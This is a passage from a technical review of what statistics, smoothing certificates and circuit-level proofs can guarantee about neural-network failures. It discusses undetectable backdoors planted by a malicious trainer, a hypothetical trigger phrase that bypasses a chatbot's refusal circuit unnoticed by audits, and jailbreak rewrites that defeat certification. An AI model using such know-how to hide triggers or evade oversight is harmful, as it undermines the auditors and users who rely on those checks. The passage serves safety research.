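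The estimate also depends on the input distribution. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the method needs a distribution with an explicit formula. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle data known only through examples, such as a log of users' prompts.

The result supports only an estimate of a rare event's probability, not an upper bound, because the true probability can be higher or lower than the estimate.

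Someone who builds a network to defeat the method can make the error large. Suppose four neurons each output +1 or −1, any three of them behave like independent fair coins, and the product of all four is always +1. Every cumulant up to order three is then the same as for four independent fair coins, and so is the extra number that the method tracks for K = 3, because it involves only pairs of neurons. But all four neurons output +1 with probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 for independent coins.

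Suppose the network fails when every value in ten separate groups of this kind is +1. The true failure probability is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. With independent coins, it would be 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A method with K = 3 receives the same description in both cases and must return the same answer, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A larger K would detect this design, but the designer could then use larger groups.

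Even an exact probability of failure would not rule out the worst case. In the tampered network described earlier, the planted neurons respond to ordinary inputs with probability below 10⁻¹⁶. A correct estimate would therefore be tiny, but the attacker could still activate the neurons at will.

### Training on the estimate

Wu and Hilton mainly hope to use these estimates to reduce the probability of failure, not only to report it. A developer could add the estimated probability to the loss, so that training lowers it. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. An estimate that needs no such inputs would, unlike adversarial training, let developers train against a failure without first finding inputs that cause it.

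Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. Suppose a dangerous event has probability 10⁻⁷ and a loss of one million, so it adds 0.1 to the average loss. A million random examples have a 90% chance of not including the event, in which case ordinary training on them would do nothing to prevent it. An accurate estimate calculated from the weights would include the 0.1 at every step, so training would penalize the event from the start.

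Their first test was the imitation experiment mentioned earlier, in which the student network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 examples. The student had width 8, its random teacher had width 16, and both had 4 hidden layers. They treated the two as a single network with the same input fed to both halves, then used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the average squared difference between the two outputs.

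They suggest that the type of error, as well as the lack of guarantees for partly trained weights, may explain the shortfall. Errors from random batches differ at each step and tend to cancel out, while the estimator's error is systematic and can keep pushing the weights in the same direction. The test included no rare, harmful event, so it showed that a network can be trained on such an estimate, but not that doing so makes the network safer.

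Training a network to lower the estimate can make the failure rarer, but it can also move the weights to values where the estimate is too low. The four-neuron groups show that such values exist, and a guarantee that averages over random weights does not cover weights chosen for their low estimates.

Using the method on a large model would require accurate estimates throughout training, which do not exist yet. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the centre's executive director notes that nobody can use GPT-5.6's internal workings to predict how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems. The post gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include explaining trained models automatically, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

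## What averages can guarantee against adversarial inputs

Averages and variances can support some claims about attacks, even though an attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Statistics of random networks are enough to prove that nearly every input has a close neighbour with a different answer. An average over deliberately added noise can prove that a particular input has no such neighbour within a certain distance. But cryptographers have shown that a saboteur can plant a trigger in some networks that no test an auditor has time to run will detect.

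### A small change in the right direction

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a network's answer. The simplest case is a linear function, f(x) = w·x, whose sign is the answer. Let x have d = 10,000 entries and length √d = 100, and draw each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Then w has length close to 1, and f(x) follows a bell curve with variance 1.

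Suppose f(x) is 0.9. Moving x a distance of 1, or 1% of its length, in the direction opposite to w lowers the output to −0.1 and flips the answer. Over random draws of w, a change of 1% is enough to flip the answer 68% of the time, and a change of 3% is enough 99.7% of the time.

A change of length 1 in a random direction moves the output by only about 0.01, because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w. Such a change flips the answer about 0.3% of the time. In d dimensions, a random change has to be about √d times as long as a well-chosen one to have the same effect. A developer who tested this function with random noise would think it very stable. For this reason, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin warn in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that testing an AI system only against random disturbances is not enough.

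### Random ReLU networks

The same attack works on a nonlinear network if the network is almost linear near x. A proof has to show that the output at x is not unusually large in magnitude, that the gradient ∇f(x) is not too small, and that the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attacker needs to move. Under these conditions, a step along or against the gradient flips the sign of the output.

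Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost every draw of the weights, an attacker who follows the gradient in many small steps flips the answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

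Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random two-layer network, even one much wider than the input. With a smooth activation function, the curvature of the network function f is at most about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The gradient therefore changes appreciably only over distances comparable to √d, while the attacker needs a step of length about 1 for an input of length √d. In ReLU networks, a single direction works for almost any input, and the attacker only has to choose whether to add or subtract it. This direction is the sum of the neurons' input weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight.

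*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the upper limit on width. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x. The theorem also covers the infinite-width Gaussian processes of mean-field theory, so extra width does not protect a random network.

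Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step also finds an adversarial perturbation in random convolutional networks, with probability at least 95%. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, so it excludes ReLU. They note that a perturbation of size ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear function usually needs a change of that order.

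These theorems fix the input and average over networks, but they also limit how many networks can withstand the attack on many inputs. Suppose that, for every input, the attack fails on at most 1% of random networks. It then fails on at most 1% of all network-input pairs, so by Markov's inequality, at most 10% of networks can withstand it on more than 10% of inputs. Daniely and Schacham use this argument to show that most random networks are vulnerable on most inputs, whatever the input distribution.

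Bartlett and colleagues prove that the result changes for very deep networks. A random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, each of a suitable width, usually gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. This is the extreme form of the effect described earlier, in which a deep ReLU network gradually makes all inputs look alike. Small changes can't fool such a network, but only because its output barely depends on the input's direction.

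The main omission in this line of work is training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In a small experiment from 2020, Daniely and Schacham trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. With images scaled to length 28, they found an adversarial example a few units away from most images. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proved for a simplified network that training approaches the most robust solution, but the remaining gap almost always shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. To halve the gap, a developer would have to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

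### Vulnerability that comes from the data

Another group of theorems makes assumptions about the inputs and none about the network. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example. Draw points at random from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and label each by the sign of its first coordinate. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/n. With n = 10,000, the first coordinate is typically about 0.01, and about 95% of the points lie within 0.02 of the boundary between the two classes. A change of about 2% of a point's length is then enough to change the answer of even a perfect classifier. (In this example the correct label changes too, so the classifier is unstable but not wrong.)

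Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can lie further than ε from a set containing at least half of the probability. When α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows, almost every point is close to any given large set, such as a large set of points to which a classifier gives a different label.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies this to images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the cube of possible images, and that the density of real images of that class never exceeds U. Then the probability that an image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε is at least

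1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 2 and ε = 1, this is 98.6%. With 10,000 pixel values, a change of length 1 can alter each value by only 0.01.

The theorem's weak point is U, because a class of real photographs fills a minute part of the cube and so has an enormous density. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates the volume of a box around each class in three image collections, writing it as e^(−λn). For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average λ was 0.80. With three colours, n is 3,072, so U is more than 10^1000. The theorem then gives no information unless the attacker may change a typical pixel value by about half the range from black to white. Real attacks needed changes of about 0.01 of that range or less. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ rose to 2.91, which makes the bound even weaker.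 These figures are rough because calculating the volumes required adding many altered copies of each picture, but the bound fails by a huge margin.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in sets of small volume. Real images seem to meet this condition, but it is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Daniely and Schacham give a simpler reason to think that robust classifiers exist, which is that people recognise images without being fooled by small adversarial changes. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had concluded from measurements on real datasets that concentration of measure was not the only cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples.

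Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 models at each resolution, including some with defences, and measured the smallest change that fooled them on 90% of the images. For one adversarially trained network on the seed pictures, the mean squared change per pixel value fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The typical change to a pixel value was 2.4 times smaller, compared with the factor of 6.25 predicted by the 1/√d rule for random networks. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label. The researchers do not know how much of this comes from the geometry of the data and how much from the networks.

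### What adversarial training costs

The standard defence is adversarial training, which here means training the network on each example after the most harmful permitted change. This often makes the network less accurate on unaltered inputs. In simple models, theorists can calculate this loss of accuracy exactly.

Suppose a classifier tells two classes apart using two measurements. The first measurement averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate linear classifier weights the first 40 times as heavily as the second and is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker who can move the input by 0.2 can shift the first measurement by twice its average, which reduces accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only the second measurement is right 84% of the time without an attack and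 79% with one.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the best possible trade-off for a model that predicts a number as θ·x, where the entries of x are independent standard normal numbers. An attacker who can move x by ε can shift the prediction by ε‖θ‖, and will always shift it in the direction that makes the error larger. If the ordinary error has standard deviation s, the average squared error under attack is

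s² + 2√(2/π) · s · ε‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖².

For a given ε, the mean squared error under the best attack on every input therefore depends only on s and ‖θ‖. Suppose that the true coefficients have length 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 and ε is 0.5. A model with the true coefficients has a mean squared error of 1, or 2.05 under attack. Halving the coefficients raises the ordinary error to 1.25 but lowers the error under attack to 1.76. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best trade-offs between the two errors always come from shrinking the true coefficients in this way, even with unlimited data.

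They also calculated that adversarial training lowers the ordinary error as well when there are fewer examples than coefficients, because it reduces how much the model fits noise, but raises the ordinary error when examples are plentiful. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) does similar calculations for linear classifiers. It splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the attacker can push across the boundary. When the numbers of dimensions and examples are large, eight equations determine both errors. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions agreed well with the equations.

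Whether a defence reduces accuracy depends on which features the attacker changes. Training can remove the boundary error without reducing accuracy if the attacker mainly changes features unrelated to the label. If the attacker changes features that help predict the label, as in the example with two measurements, the classifier has to rely on them less and loses accuracy. Tanner and colleagues also found that when all features are equally useful and equally fragile, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are abundant.

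Recent papers differ on how general the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy for a simplified transformer that sorts points from two overlapping bell curves, except in special cases such as equal noise in every direction. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) questions whether robustness must reduce accuracy. It bounds the geometric error of adversarial training, which is roughly how far the decision boundary lies from the ideal one, and the bound does not get worse in higher dimensions. It also cites an earlier suggestion that robust classifiers lose accuracy because the available models are too simple. The two positions are compatible because a classifier for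 overlapping classes must either rely on evidence that an adversary can easily change or work with less evidence, while a flexible model may be able to separate well-spaced classes robustly without losing accuracy.

Population-level statistical theories can predict how many inputs an attacker can exploit in a typical model trained on data of a known kind. They do not identify those inputs or guarantee anything about a particular network.

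### A certificate from Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing does certify individual inputs. Take any classifier F. To classify x, the developer makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, runs F on them all and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, G. Let p be the probability that F gives the answer "cat" on a noisy copy of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above 1/2, G answers "cat" for every input closer to x than

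R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the probability below it.

To derive this, suppose that an attacker moves x by a vector δ of length r. The noisy copies are now centred on x + δ. We know nothing about F except that it says "cat" on a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, so we have to assume that it does so in the places that the noise now reaches least often. The move multiplies the probability density at the point x + z by

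exp( δ·z/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible F therefore says "cat" everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and nowhere beyond it. For a fraction p of the original copies to fall behind this boundary, it must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the new centre, so the probability of "cat" is still at least

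Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This stays above 1/2 until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5, the network still labels at least 91% of the noisy copies "cat". If the attacker moves it by 1, the guaranteed share falls to 63%.

The proof works because two clouds of Gaussian noise with nearby centres overlap heavily in any number of dimensions, so no function can have very different averages over them. Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance between the centres. A guarantee against attackers needs this kind of bound on sensitivity, which the variance of an activation could not provide. The bound also doesn't depend on how often users send particular inputs, because the only randomness in the proof is the noise the developer adds.

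Smoothing removes small isolated pockets of wrong answers, but it can't move a nearby boundary farther away. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. Smoothing the random linear function from the start of this section would therefore certify a typical input only against changes of about 1% of its length.

### How far the certificate reaches

The developer does not know p and has to estimate it from N noisy copies. Even if every copy gives the same answer, p could be slightly below 1. In that case, p is at least 0.001^(1/N) with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This bound limits R, as the table shows for σ = 0.5.

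| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 5 would take about 10²⁴ copies. The developer can increase σ instead, but stronger noise hides more of the image, so F makes more mistakes.

The certificate applies to G and not to F, which may still be easy to fool. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an attacker who submits 1,000 inputs could expect one invalid certificate. And the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an attack that exploits this by searching for altered images around which the smoothed classifier certifiably gives the same wrong answer.

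The certified distance is also short. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 pixel values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer on 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of length up to 0.5. No other method had given certificates at that scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers later obtained larger radii by training F adversarially and developed versions for other shapes of region. It also lists several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models. *Treatment of Statistical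 Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still ranked smoothing as the strongest certification method, and named the time it takes as its main weakness. A smoothed classifier may need 10,000 runs for each answer.

Language models need a different kind of noise, such as hiding a random part of the text, because numbers can't be added to words. Suppose a language model labels prompts as harmful or harmless. The developer gives it many copies of a 100-token prompt, each showing only 10 randomly chosen tokens, and takes the majority label. If an attacker replaces m tokens, the label can change only on copies that show at least one of them. With six replacements, about 48% of copies do. If the model originally labeled 99% of copies harmful, it must still label at least 51% harmful, so the majority label can't change, but this guarantee fails at seven replacements.

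But few models can recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. If the developer shows the model half of the tokens instead, a single replaced token appears in 50% of copies, and even a model that is right on 99% of them gets no certificate. The method also gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, as jailbreak writers often do. And it certifies a verdict with a few possible values, whereas a chatbot's answer can be any text.

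### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Bastounis and colleagues describe several results that suggest measuring a network more thoroughly may not reveal sabotage. In one, for a suitable data distribution, there are pairs of networks with perfect accuracy and almost identical weights, but only one network in each pair is stable. Any statistic that varies smoothly with the weights would be nearly the same for both. In another, an attacker alters a few weights so that a network gives a chosen answer on one target input, without changing its performance on a large validation set.

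*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) contains the strongest result of this kind. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the network's answers. It is undetectable if no test with a feasible running time can tell the sabotaged network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

A malicious trainer can give any machine-learning model a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal to an auditor who can only run the model on inputs of their choice. This is a theorem that assumes the existence of secure digital signatures, which computers use to check where a software update came from.

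Another theorem covers auditors who have the weights, architecture and training data. It applies to a narrower class of networks, those that learn from random features. Training leaves their random first layer fixed and adjusts only what comes after it. The saboteur uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, full access to the trained network does not help the auditor detect the tampering.

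For networks in this class, the theorem rules out detection by any statistic that an auditor can feasibly compute, including means, cumulants, eigenvalues and estimated failure probabilities. It also rules out detection by any feasible search for circuits. According to the paper, a saboteur can also make a classifier that looks adversarially robust even though every input has an adversarial example.

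It is less clear how much this matters for language models. They learn their features, so the theorem about full access does not cover them, and an auditor with the weights may be able to find their backdoors. The theorems also concern deliberate sabotage, so they are no reason to think that ordinary training hides its accidental failures equally well. But an auditor who can't trust the trainer can't treat clean test results as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

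### Blocking a trigger without finding it

Smoothing can protect a user from an undetected backdoor, because the smoothing theorem holds for every F, including a sabotaged one. If the user draws the noise from a trusted source of random numbers, a trigger that changes the input by less than R cannot change the smoothed answer. A larger trigger, such as a secret phrase in a prompt, can still work.

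For a few tasks, random inputs give protection against triggers of any size. Suppose that the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of the input's entries, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number, and that tests have shown F to be wrong on at most 1% of random inputs. To get the answer for x, the user draws a random input r and computes

F(x + r) − F(r).

If F were always right, this would equal the correct answer for x, because the correct function is linear. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, whatever x is, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the most common result from 11 independent draws of r reduces the chance of error to at most about 3 in 100 million.

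That bound holds for every x, including an input that the saboteur designed as a trigger, because F never receives x. So an average claim, which ordinary testing can establish, implies a worst-case claim about a new procedure. The method works only if a known rule connects the correct answer for x with the correct answers for random inputs. Sums have such a rule, but nobody knows one for chatbot requests, where adding random text to a question does not change the right answer in any predictable way.

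## What circuit-level accounts can guarantee

Population-level statistics rarely reveal which input will make a network fail. A circuit-level account sometimes does. Gao and colleagues, for example, used one to predict that long lists would cause their model to close brackets wrongly. But researchers usually test a circuit by averaging over prompts, so the evidence for it has many of the same gaps as ordinary testing. A few circuits have led to proofs, mostly about average accuracy.

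### Finding a circuit and testing it

Researchers start with one behaviour, such as closing a quotation, and a set of prompts that call for it. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components (neurons, attention heads or, in image classifiers, filters) and look for a small part of the graph that produces the behaviour by itself. They mainly use patching, which means overwriting a component's activation while the network runs. The new value may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. If the behaviour persists, the network probably didn't need that component for it.

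A simple search goes through the components one by one, permanently patches each one that the behaviour can do without, and keeps the rest as the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that this circuit can be larger than necessary, because patching two components together sometimes preserves the behaviour even though patching either one alone does not.

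The circuit then gets a score for faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is patched. A common score is

1 − (L_circuit − L) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the average loss of the full network, L_circuit is the loss with only the circuit working, and L₀ is the loss with all the components under study set to zero. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this score for parts of a small language model, averaging over 10,000 tokens.

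Suppose that L is 2 nats, L₀ is 6 and L_circuit is 2.04. The circuit then scores 99%. The extra 0.04 nats of loss could come from a small error on every prompt, or entirely from one prompt in 250 on which the circuit's loss is 10 nats higher than the network's.

A rarer path may not affect the score at all. Suppose that a chatbot refuses harmful requests through a circuit of 20 attention heads, but a neuron outside the circuit makes it comply whenever the request contains a certain phrase. One harmful request in 10,000 contains the phrase. A researcher holds every component outside the circuit at its average activation, tries 1,000 random harmful requests, and finds that the circuit makes the same decision as the full chatbot on 990 of them, a score of 99%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 requests contained the phrase. On requests that do contain it, the circuit refuses and the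 chatbot complies, so the score would be 0%.

From this test, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the circuit and the chatbot agree on at least 98% of harmful requests. This is only a typical-case claim, and it requires a random sample of requests. Researchers often write prompts from a template instead, and the resulting score may not carry over to what users type.

### Checking every input in a region

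A circuit that matches the network on the tested inputs can fail to match it on inputs very close to them. Hadad and colleagues showed this with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. They joined each network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and forbade the two outputs from differing by more than a fixed tolerance. The input set was all small alterations of some chosen images.

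In one experiment, researchers first found circuits in the usual way, by testing on samples. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits matched the network on the whole set of inputs. The researchers then repeated the search, removing a component only when a verifier could prove that the circuit would still match. Every circuit found this way matched, and the circuits were only a little larger. For handwritten digits, they had about 16 neurons instead of 13, but the search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. For small colour photographs, it took about 50 minutes.

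Of the circuits that worked when the researchers patched the other components with zeros or their average values, between 33% and 63% still worked when those components took other values they could actually have.

Hadad and colleagues prove a worst-case claim, since it covers every input in the set. But they prove only that the circuit matches the network, so someone would still have to show that the circuit behaves safely. The networks were small image classifiers, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

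### Proofs that use the mechanism

The most detailed proofs from circuits concern a simpler task, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to do this, each with one attention head and no MLP layers.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 60, 35, 57, 60 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as 57, and about 98% of the total. The copying is reliable for numbers above about 7, so it should cause errors only when all four numbers are small, which happens in about one list in 10,000.

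The researchers proved that a model's average accuracy over all 17 million possible lists is at least some number b. Each proof combines a calculation of b from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy by running the model on every list, but the computation required grows rapidly with the length of the list. Lists of eight numbers would take more than 17 million times as many operations as lists of four.

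A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. The model must be right on 12, 35, 60, 20 if it is right on all the simpler lists that keep the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 60, 20 and 35, 35, 60, 20. The calculation saves more time by ignoring the order of the earlier numbers and counting a list as wrong if any order might fail. The researchers call it the cubic proof because it considers every combination of three numbers.

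The shortest proofs consider only pairs of numbers. They rely on more of the mechanism, particularly the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. The calculation can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst member of the group each time.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
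| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best proof using pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds largely because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of the model affect the score of the correct answer, and both depend on the same number y. The first part contributes −4 when y is 1 and +4 when y is 2, and the second contributes the opposite, so their total is always 0. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets −8, because it uses y = 1 for one part and y = 2 for the other. The researchers reduce this error by averaging the second part over everything except y, adding that average to the first part, and only then taking the minimums. This gives exactly 0 in the example, and in their proofs it doubled the accuracy they could prove.

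Among proofs of the same length, the bound was generally tighter for models whose attention followed the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general method for judging explanations. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy, then checks how tight the bound is and how much computation it takes. The paper calls the bound worst-case because the program assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, but the accuracy it bounds is still an average.

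An average accuracy of at least 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 17 million lists. But the cubic calculation counts a list as correct only if the argument proves that the model gets it right, so the same proof supports a worst-case claim about every list it counts. If a developer accepted only those lists, an attacker could not make the model fail, regardless of how often each list came up.

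### Small errors and larger models

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small parts of the weights that they can't explain. The table that determines attention between any two numbers is the product of several smaller matrices. One simple pattern dominates this table, and replacing the table with that pattern causes little error, but confirming this by multiplying out the matrices takes time. When the researchers instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became worthless.

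For example, if 10,000 unexplained terms are each +0.001 or −0.001 with random signs, their total is typically about 0.1 but could be as large as 10. An estimate can use 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless its author can show that the signs don't all agree. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. In such cases, no proof can be both short and tight.

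Other work has extended these proofs to networks with ordinary neuron layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Previous researchers had treated the layer of ReLU neurons as a black box or listed its output for every input. The paper formally proves that the neurons together approximate an integral by a sum. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that combine two operations, such as two rearrangements of five objects, into one. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The new explanation also gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same task, which the paper argues were incomplete.

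All these proofs required people to work out the mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate that step with a crosscoder, a dictionary of features like that of a sparse autoencoder, except that one list of active features has to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If each feature acted independently, a proof could follow them one at a time. In practice several features feed into the same neuron, and together with the other errors of reconstruction this gives a bound of the form

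error after layer l ≤ K · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a disturbance. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the bound after ten layers is 102. With K = 1, it would be 1.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained informative bounds within single neuron layers but none for the whole model, partly because features interact a great deal. On average, the largest feature at a neuron supplied only 30% of the neuron's total input, ignoring signs. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made the reconstruction error 20% larger. With a milder penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's faithfulness in a middle layer, compared with 10% without a penalty. But even with every feature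 kept, faithfulness fell from above 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

### When several explanations fit

Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which two quite different circuits explain the same network. The network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Component 1 copies x₂. Components 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Components 4 and 5 are both 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Component 6 is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, and so do 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂.

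Component 1 produces this output by itself when all the others are set to 0. Components 2 and 4 together also produce it without component 1. But switching off any one of the first five components breaks the full network. Switching off component 2, for example, changes the output whenever x₁ is 1. A researcher who found only the circuit made of component 1 might wrongly conclude that component 2 is irrelevant.

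*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In each case, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests that researchers use to show that a network follows a particular algorithm.

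A valid proof of a bound holds even if the explanation that led to it isn't the only correct one. Predictions are less secure, because two explanations that fit every test so far may lead to different predictions about an untested input, or about what will happen if a developer removes a component to make the model safer.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

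"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports how disabling each transistor in a simulated processor, one at a time, affected three video games. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might have called those needed only for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". But these transistors did simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that happened to be essential in only one of the three games.

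Statistical methods did no better. Jonas and Kording measured how transistors' activity varied with screen brightness, how it correlated between transistors, and how active each region of the chip was on average. They also reduced the activity to a few main patterns. These analyses revealed some real structure, including the chip's clock signal, but not how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

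This result is evidence against the methods as neuroscientists commonly use them, but not evidence that such a machine can't be understood. Researchers who study neural networks can also test a proposed algorithm step by step, as Gao and colleagues did when they traced information about the type of quotation mark from one component to the next. But the experiment with disabled transistors is a direct warning for safety work. If switching off a neuron stops a model from giving harmful answers in a test, the neuron may do a general job that those answers need, and the model could still give other harmful answers without it.

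### What standard to ask for

Since nobody has an informative proof for a whole language model, researchers disagree about how much assurance to seek. Those who demand proof argue that it covers inputs no tester has tried and doesn't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Even a small gap could matter if an attacker, or the model itself, is likely to find it.

In *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, Vaintrob argues that both enthusiasts and sceptics of interpretability wrongly assume that only a mathematical proof of safe behaviour would be enough. People predict that the sun will rise tomorrow without modelling every particle in it, and engineers predict the strength of a bridge without calculating it from the bridge's atoms. We trust these predictions because they rest on regularities that hold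 across a very wide range of conditions.

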